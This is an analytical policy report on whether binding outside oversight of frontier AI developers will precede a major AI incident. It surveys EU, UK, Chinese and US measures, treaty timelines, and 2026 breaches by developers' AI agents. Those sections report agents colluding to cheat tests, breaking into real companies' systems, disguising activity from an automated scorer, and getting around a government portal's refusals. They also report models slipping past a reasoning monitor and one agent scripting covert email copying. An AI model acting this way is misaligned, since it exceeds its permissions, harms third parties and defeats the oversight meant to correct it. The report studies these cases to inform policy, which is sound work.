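European law may also reach models that a company has finished and uses internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover systemic-risk models. However, the Act defines putting into service as use in the Union, so a company that ran such a model only in its Californian offices could probably argue that it had neither put a system into service nor placed the model on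 the market. For now, European law offers little dependable oversight of unreleased models in the United States.

### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is a capable examiner, but it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, which is level 1 oversight. The European safety code's drafters praised the institute for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and urged the Commission to copy its methods, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but no frontier AI bill appears to be before Parliament. Even a bill introduced in early 2027 would need time to pass and probably more time to take effect.

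China has had compulsory rules for longer. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence public opinion. Regulators can keep a service from launching, which is a level 4 power. But the assessments focus heavily on the content a model produces for the public, including political content, and the measures exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell theirs. Someone who counts any state control over any leading developer could say that China adopted oversight years ago, but the Chinese rules make almost no difference to oversight of catastrophic risk at American companies.

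### Talks between the United States and China, and at the United Nations

At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

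Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Its aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That month Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

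None of this reaches even level 1, because neither government has agreed to let anyone examine its companies. Shared testing methods could make a later inspection agreement easier to write, but neither side has shown any sign of wanting one.

The United Nations' work on AI is also advisory. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can inspect a developer. The Council of Europe, a separate body from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024. The convention lets each country decide how to deal with risks from private companies, and it does not provide for inspectors.

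### How long a treaty would take

Treaties that let outsiders inspect sensitive facilities have usually taken many years. The United States presented a draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1984. Countries began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997, 13 years after the draft. The convention is a useful comparison because its inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants.

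An agreement between two countries can be faster, though not always by enough. The United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in November 1981, signed a treaty with on-site inspections in December 1987, and brought it into force in June 1988. The process took six and a half years, including a long break after the Soviet side walked out.

A binding agreement on AI inspections would have to go from no public draft to entry into force in about three years to arrive before 2030. Two cases are too few to establish a reliable average, and governments could move faster if they were frightened enough. But with the American president opposed to international regulation, the chance of an agreement by then is probably below 5 percent.

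A treaty that only required countries to report incidents could come sooner. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force in October. An AI version could build on the channel between the United States and China, but it would not put an examiner inside any company. The nuclear convention moved so quickly because a disaster had just happened, so an AI treaty that came about in the same way would come after a major incident.

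## Has a major AI incident already happened, and how likely is a worse one?

Major incidents at threshold A have already happened several times. During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. No known breach has reached threshold B or C. An incident at threshold B is quite possible by the end of 2028, mainly because criminals now use similar agents, but one at threshold C is much less likely.

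### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and agents that could not solve the test searched for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

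Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its network on 19 July and traced the attack to its models the next day. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signals that OpenAI missed. In late May, for example, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not understand what this meant.

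OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used a shared message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt (2026)). The investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July, even though the first message dates from 12 May.

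The attack met one part of threshold C, since the agents evaded their developer's control and no human directed them. But nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger clearly while there is still time to act on it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, agreed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, but added that it might be the last. Some agents disguised their activity, which is one reason to take her worry seriously. However, AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people.

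### Breaches by other developers' agents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were supposed to be sealed off but had internet access by mistake. The damage differed from case to case:

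- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter the company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

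Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company's first search had missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation that had not yet begun.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. In July it blamed mainly a badly configured test, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. A regulator who relied on the July explanation would have judged the models too favourably.

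Outside testing has its own risks. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. If governments make testing compulsory, more evaluators will handle models with their usual safeguards switched off, and they will need secure places to do it.

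In May, a Google Gemini model reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and broke into three companies' systems, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, also after a setup error (NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*). Press reports on both cases are brief and mention no lasting damage.

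The Australian breach was different because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines when the Medicare statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests, and it found a way into areas closed to the public. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that OpenAI found the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach publicly on 24 September and criticised the delay, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and wrote files to a government server. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it reached patient records, according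 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

On 15 October the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI developers had told it of more cases, in which agents reached the live systems of several Indian organisations. The agents had read business records, including personal data, and none of the victims had noticed (Aryan, *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*). A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). Some of these cases may overlap with breaches that the two companies had already disclosed.

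| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who found or reported it | Known harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth breach | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic, in August | Entry to outside systems | A |
| Anthropic, first three breaches | From April | 30 July | Anthropic, in July | Stolen data and credentials, deleted records, malicious software on 15 systems | A |
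| Google | May | By late September | Google reported it | Entry to three companies' systems | A |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | OpenAI, in August | Access to non-public files, files written to a server | A |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI named on 21 July | Hugging Face | Limited private data and credentials taken | A |
| Meta | By August | August | Meta reported it | Entry to one company's systems | A |
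| Indian organisations | Before mid-October | 15 October | The developers | Business and personal records read | A |

The true number of breaches is probably higher. Developers found most of these cases by searching old records, and a company that hasn't searched its records may have breaches it doesn't know about. The January breach also took about eight months to become public and the Medicare breach took 98 days, so a breach from October or November 2026 could easily stay unknown until well into 2027.

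### Cases from October to December

By 17 September, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents of misbehaviour by its models (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Companies and journalists have since reported others, though not all of them were breaches.

On 20 October about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and private test results. A research company, Trajectory Labs, had given them an impossible task and told them never to stop. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Epoch AI noticed the activity and studied it. The agents apparently got nothing confidential, so the case falls short of threshold A, but it shows that people outside the big developers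 can set off similar behaviour with a badly chosen task.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 28 October 2026) describes agents entering Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The breach meets threshold A only if Anthropic had not authorised it.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, so nobody was harmed.

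In December an autonomous AI attacker tried to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Those two breaches meet threshold A if the attacker was as autonomous as the report suggests.

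The closest candidate for threshold B is a set of outages in the United States in November, which included a halt to flights. AND Magazine reports that the government denied any foreign state was responsible and that Senator Jack Reed called for an independent investigation. The magazine says AI could cause outages in future but gives no evidence that it caused these.

Some people would say AI reached threshold B earlier, because families have sued AI companies over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. The estimates later in this section exclude those deaths because it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in them, and because each involved one person's use of a product rather than a single event affecting many people.

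### Do attacks that people direct count?

In the developers' own cases, nobody told the agents to attack a real organisation, but criminals and spies also use AI agents to attack victims they choose. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations. The group broke into only a handful, but Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. Anthropic detected the campaign that month and disclosed it in November (Fortune, 2025).

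The attacks have since grown. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes an AI-run campaign from September 2026 that exploited flaws in print-management software and compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. In *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, Townsend (2026) writes that Spain's data protection agency was investigating a report the same month that an AI agent had broken into a system and read personal data.

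Threshold A refers to an AI system breaching an organisation, but it is unclear whether a system acting on a criminal's orders qualifies. It makes sense to count these attacks when forecasting how much damage AI does, but it makes more sense to exclude them when forecasting whether developers can control their models. However, an outside examiner could also check how well a developer prevents misuse.

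### Which came first, the breaches or the Illinois law?

If only the developers' own accidents count, the dates a forecaster compares determine whether SB 315 or a breach came first at threshold A.

| | Law signed (6 July 2026) | First audit finished (2028 at the earliest) |
|---|---|---|
| **First breach happens (January 2026)** | Incident first | Incident first |
| **First breach becomes public (16 July 2026)** | Oversight first, by ten days | Incident first |

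Anthropic's January breach, the start of its April cases, Google's May case and the Medicare breach all preceded the signature, but the public did not yet know about any of them. NDTV Profit's article dates the Medicare breach to both June and 18 July, and the later date would put it after the signature. The Australian government's account dates it to June.

If attacks directed by people also count, the incident came first in all four cells, because Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign almost eight months before the signature.

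The date a breach was disclosed is the one that matters for judging whether it pushed legislators to act, because they can't respond to a breach they haven't heard of. For judging whether oversight arrived in time to prevent harm, it makes more sense to compare the date of the breach with the date of the first audit. At threshold A, an incident has already occurred before the first audit. At thresholds B and C, the signature came before any incident, but it is still undecided whether the first audit will too.

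### Reasons to expect a worse incident

Ordinary cyberattacks offer a rough starting point for threshold B. At least four caused serious national disruption between 2017 and 2024: WannaCry in British hospitals (2017), NotPetya in Ukraine (2017), the attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States (2021), and the attack on the American health payments company Change Healthcare (2024). That is about one every two years, and none needed AI agents. If the next one relies heavily on agents, many people will call it a major AI incident.

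Agents are likely to be involved in a growing share of attacks. CERT-In reported that in recent AI-driven criminal campaigns, the time before an attack did damage fell from days to hours. Victims who had only partly repaired their systems were attacked again on a larger scale. According to AND Magazine, the FBI warned on 13 November that hackers were using an open-source AI tool to automate entire intrusions. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* relays a security consultant's claim that agents stole data from a company and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified that account, but if it is right, a similar attack on a hospital network or a payments company could reach threshold B.

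Recent models are also increasingly able to sustain long attacks with many steps, according to tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. A developer can watch for misuse of a model it runs itself, but it can't monitor or switch off a copy that a criminal has downloaded.

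A developer's own agents could also cause a disaster by accident. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that losses of control had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets. The July agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to a test. If they had inferred that the answers were in a hospital's records system, they might have done much more harm with the same skills.

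The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing some models with extra biological safeguards, because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A biological attack is one of the more plausible ways AI could contribute to more than 50 deaths, but an attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and time. We can infer little from the cases Anthropic stopped about how close anyone came to carrying out an attack.

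### Reasons to expect a low rate

The main reason for optimism is how little physical harm the breaches have done. Developers' agents have carried out at least a dozen known intrusions, and none is known to have injured anyone or caused an essential service to fail. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercise, never tried to hide evidence of their actions and sometimes tried to stop. The larger criminal campaigns also often achieved less than their reach suggests. For example, the attackers in the print-software campaign did not gain full control of the networks of most victims that researchers identified.

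Many of the breaches also relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, which organisations know how to fix. AI can help defenders too. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring first flagged the attack in July, and its staff used an AI model to analyse it in hours rather than days. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work, so they had to use an open-source model. AI also helped researchers find two critical flaws in the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites before the flaws led to any widely reported disaster, though attackers can search for such flaws too.

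The companies have changed their practices as well. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem, and has since tightened its monitoring and its requirements for outside partners. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and began isolating its tests more strictly. Pauses like these lower the risk, but a company can end them whenever it chooses.

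Anthropic tested whether its newer models behave better by simulating its worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still high for models that companies run thousands of times. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on a real network.

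The safeguards have gaps too. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. But a separate monitor, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. The Medicare breach casts doubt on that, at least for OpenAI's models, because the agent's only task was to look up statistics.

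### A rough estimate

The evidence suggests about a 40 percent chance that an AI incident reaches threshold B by the end of 2028. Nationally disruptive cyberattacks were common enough before AI agents that another one in the next two years is more likely than not, and attackers will probably use agents in it. The estimate is below 50 percent because investigators may not be able to show that AI played a central part. It also depends on the definition, and might reasonably be 60 percent if any attack in which AI helped counts, or 15 percent if only agents acting without human direction count.

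A probability of about 5 percent seems reasonable for threshold C. People would usually be directing a criminal attack that caused more than $1 billion in losses, so the state definition would exclude it. The incidents that would count are mostly a working AI-assisted weapon or an unsupervised agent that causes enormous damage, and nothing in 2026 came close to either. But models could change a great deal in two years, and before 2026 few people would have expected 700 agents to attack a company together.

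## Do incidents bring about oversight?

Serious incidents often lead to stricter oversight, but usually because an existing regulator uses its powers or gains new ones. They lead to a new overseer much less often, and the United States has no frontier AI regulator for an incident to strengthen. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's admission in July 2026, the breaches had led to pauses, bills, hearings and a voluntary accord, but no federal law had followed by early December.

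### The warning-shot hypothesis

According to the warning-shot hypothesis, an incident short of catastrophe would lead governments to adopt oversight that they otherwise would not. Kahn and Forlini (2026) write in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts had long expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The reasoning is that governments find it hard to justify rules against an abstract danger. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a visible failure makes this easier, because governments can respond to something that has happened rather than to a prediction.

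For an incident to produce a law, five things have to happen:

1. The public and officials see the harm.
2. They blame it on AI, and not on a power cut or a careless employee.
3. They understand what it reveals about future risks.
4. Someone attaches it to a proposal that is ready to pass.
5. The legislature enacts the proposal before attention fades.

The chain can easily break, even if each step is likely. If each step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have only about a 33 percent chance of being completed.

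The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of the later steps in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when someone joins all three during a short "policy window". A disaster or an election can open a window. It closes when attention moves on, when the people in power change, when nobody has a workable proposal, or when officials believe they have already dealt with the problem. A voluntary agreement could therefore close a window if enough people accept it as the solution.

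In Kingdon's account, the proposal usually exists before the disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his reform bill was struggling when Americans learned in July 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a drug law within three months. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* points out that the law's requirements went well beyond what would have prevented the thalidomide disaster. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, which reformers had already wanted.

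In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compares how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect the political agenda. He calls them potential "focusing events", meaning sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Several of the 2026 breaches don't fit this definition, because nobody outside the companies knew about them for months.

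In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) reports that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to expand the issue while others tried to contain it. The result depended partly on who had organised beforehand. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation, while hurricanes had no comparable group for much of the period Birkland studied. This is good evidence that disasters get officials' attention, but weaker evidence that they produce laws, since an issue can reach the top of the agenda and stay there without Congress passing anything.

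### Reasons for doubt

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) makes the best-known sceptical argument. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for an AI incident. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, which gave governments strong reason to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The research has few defenders and often depends on public money, so stopping it should have been relatively easy. Yet by late 2022 no global ban was in sight. AI has much richer defenders, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from it is more abstract, so Soares expected governments to do worse with AI.

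He had some sympathy for the reply that people who worry about such risks will be more senior next time, and so will have more influence. But he thought that anyone who relies on it must explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

Commenters on Soares's essay objected that the pandemic is a single case. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they acted on the Y2K computer bug and unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons before either caused a disaster. Another commenter noted that policy campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years. Later events fit that estimate fairly well. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the order covers only US federal funding, which is far short of the global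 ban Soares had in mind.

Soares was asking whether governments would coordinate well enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Independent oversight requires much less, since a yearly audit is enough for level 2. An incident could still produce an audit law even if he is right that a warning shot wouldn't make the world safe.

Other doubts apply to audit laws too. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an AI disaster would usually cause confusion. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. For a warning shot to work, she writes, people must already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and see what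 to do next, all of which takes preparation. Her scenario is plausible for a threshold B incident.

People can also get used to incidents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier cases that drew little political reaction. Between December 2025 and February 2026, for example, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the report was one passage in a 244-page document. Developers' staff may get used to incidents too. In *AIPolitics 25*, Saunders cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

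An incident might also lead to the wrong remedy. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed a major education law in less than a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. The shock led Americans to speed up the space race. An AI incident could similarly convince governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it. Lawfare warns that an unprepared government may have no option except a crackdown.

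The attack on Hugging Face prompted discussion of two conflicting remedies, neither of which would put an examiner inside a frontier developer. The company's defenders had fallen back on a Chinese open-source model. Kahn and Forlini report that Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that American policy should support competitive open models, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict them.

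Finally, a warning may come too late to act on. Early writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, often assumed that a dangerous AI would give no useful warning before it was too powerful to stop. *Preparing for a warning shot* replies that models are very capable at some tasks and poor at others, so they are likely to fail clumsily before they become that powerful. The breaches of 2026 support this view. But the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues that a government that waits for a warning may still act too late, because it needs years to hire experts and build institutions. In August its managing director for US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reporting and investigative powers to be in place before the next major incident (LawAI, 2026).

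### What followed past incidents

The table below gives the time from each incident to a change in outside oversight. If the public learned of the harm only later, the time runs from the date of disclosure.

| Incident | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (American press reports, July 1962) | Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration | 3 months |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident (March 1979) | The existing regulator tightened its rules; the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | 9 months for the industry body |
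| Enron's collapse (December 2001) | Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditing firms | 8 months to the law; first inspections in 2003 |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill (April 2010) | The Interior Department split up its offshore regulator and created a separate safety bureau | 17 months until the bureau opened |
| Equifax data breach (September 2017) | No new overseer; a settlement required outside assessments of Equifax's security | 22 months |
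| Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data (March 2018) | No new overseer; a settlement required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy controls | 16 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes (October 2018 and March 2019) | The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft; Congress later tightened its control over safety approvals by company staff | 3 days and 21 months after the second crash |
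| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack (May 2021) | The Transportation Security Administration replaced voluntary guidance with binding rules | 3 weeks |

Congress created an entirely new overseer in only one of these eight cases, and in that case one scandal might not have been enough. After Enron collapsed, the House of Representatives passed a fairly weak bill in April 2002. In June the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars in false accounting, and three weeks later the Senate passed a much stronger bill by 97 votes to 0. A series of incidents may therefore do more to bring about oversight than a single one, as long as people don't get used to them.

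The fastest responses came from agencies that already had the power to act. The aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX in three days, while Congress took 21 months to change the law. Similarly, Europe's AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their breaches using powers the EU had created two years earlier.

The closest comparisons for the United States are fields that had no strong, dedicated regulator. Before Enron, the accounting profession mostly policed itself, and neither data security nor social media privacy had a dedicated federal regulator. Of the three, only accounting got one. A lost pension or a crashed aircraft is also easier to picture than a stolen record, which may explain why the Equifax breach changed the law so little even though it exposed the data of about 147 million people.

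The two data cases suggest another route to oversight. The FTC used its general powers to impose outside assessors on Equifax and Facebook without any new law. If its current investigation of AI companies ended in similar settlements, those companies would face something close to level 2 oversight. At the pace of the earlier cases, the settlements would come between late 2027 and mid-2028. Such assessments can be weak, however. When the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook already had an outside assessor under an earlier settlement, and that assessor had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective.

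### Oversight without a disaster

Governments sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In 1974, scientists who had recently learned to splice genes from different organisms called for a halt to some of these recombinant DNA experiments. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, although no accident had happened. But the guidelines bound only institutions that received the agency's money. Congress considered several bills to cover private companies too, but passed none. This is a discouraging precedent for frontier AI, because its developers are private companies that don't depend on research grants.

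Britain created a full regulator for fertility treatment without a disaster to prompt it, but it took 13 years. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, Parliament passed a law in 1990, and the licensing authority began work in 1991.

Even broad agreement on a rule may not be enough to get it passed. The synthetic DNA industry has supported a legal requirement for companies to screen orders for dangerous viruses. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* observes that Congress has still not passed one, and argues that no recent attack has made the matter feel urgent.

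The EU's AI Act and the Illinois audit law both passed before the public knew of any breach by a developer's own agents.

### How far to trust these cases

The table is biased towards incidents that led to new oversight. People remember Enron partly because a famous law followed it, while scandals that changed nothing are easier to forget. A fair base rate would be the share of all serious incidents in a field that led to new oversight, which is almost certainly lower than the table suggests. For data breaches it would be very low, since there have been many large ones and the United States still has no general data security regulator.

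The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because it omits cases where early regulation prevented a disaster and left no incident to list. This makes disasters look more necessary for oversight than they are.

Most of the incidents in the table also did far more damage than the 2026 breaches. They killed people, wiped out savings, polluted a coastline or cut off fuel, so they are a better guide to what would follow an incident at threshold B than one at threshold A.

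### Measures already under way in July 2026

Several measures that look like responses to the breaches began earlier, including the Illinois audits and the European Commission's new powers. California passed its registry of AI auditors in September, but legislators had introduced the bill in 2025. The FTC's investigation became public in late September but may have begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the breach may not have prompted it.

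The White House had also begun to change course. Kahn and Forlini trace the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June, Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. Later that week, the government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, its more restricted public version, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI said the government had also asked it to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

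The June export controls came close to level 4 oversight, because the government in effect took a model off the market. But they relied on trade law, applied to one company and involved no regular outside examination. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration turning to increasingly drastic powers without a coherent strategy. The controls were prompted by a demonstration of what a model could do, which had harmed nobody, yet they were a stronger federal intervention than any that followed the July attack.

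### What followed the breaches

The table lists the main responses from July to December. None of them created a new legal duty for an American developer to accept outside examination.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic stops all its cyber evaluations | Voluntary |
| 23 July | Two House members unveil the AI Kill Switch Act | Not law |
| 3 August | House subcommittee leaders call OpenAI's chief executive to a briefing; 15 state attorneys general tell the company to preserve its records | Possible first steps towards investigations |
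| August | OpenAI delays its largest training runs | Voluntary and temporary |
| September | Senators from both parties demand information from OpenAI | Inquiries |
| 29 September | A nonprofit sues OpenAI over the attack | OpenAI disputes the claim |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | Held |
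| October | The federal task force says that it is considering mandatory incident reporting | Under consideration |
| 6 November | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents | Companies have replied |
| By December | House Democratic committee leaders ask five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours | A request |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories agree to hire auditors by the end of the month | Voluntary |

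Companies have sometimes been the first to act after an accident. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The paper contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes, which have many anonymous users and prompted no comparable industry response. Frontier developers are easy to identify and have reputations to protect, so they can respond quickly to their own accidents.

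Members of Congress also reacted quickly, unveiling the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The bill would require leading developers to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). Senators from both parties were still questioning OpenAI in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

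### Where the chain held and where it broke

The public and officials did eventually see the incident. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July attracted little notice until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the story spread partly because well-known companies told the public it mattered. If so, developers have a good deal of control over which incidents become warning shots. Mandatory incident reporting would reduce that control.

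Most people blamed AI, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair primarily a public relations story that advertised how powerful OpenAI's models were. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to its product. People who blame the company's test environment might ask for better computer security, while those who blame the model's behaviour are more likely to want outsiders to evaluate models.

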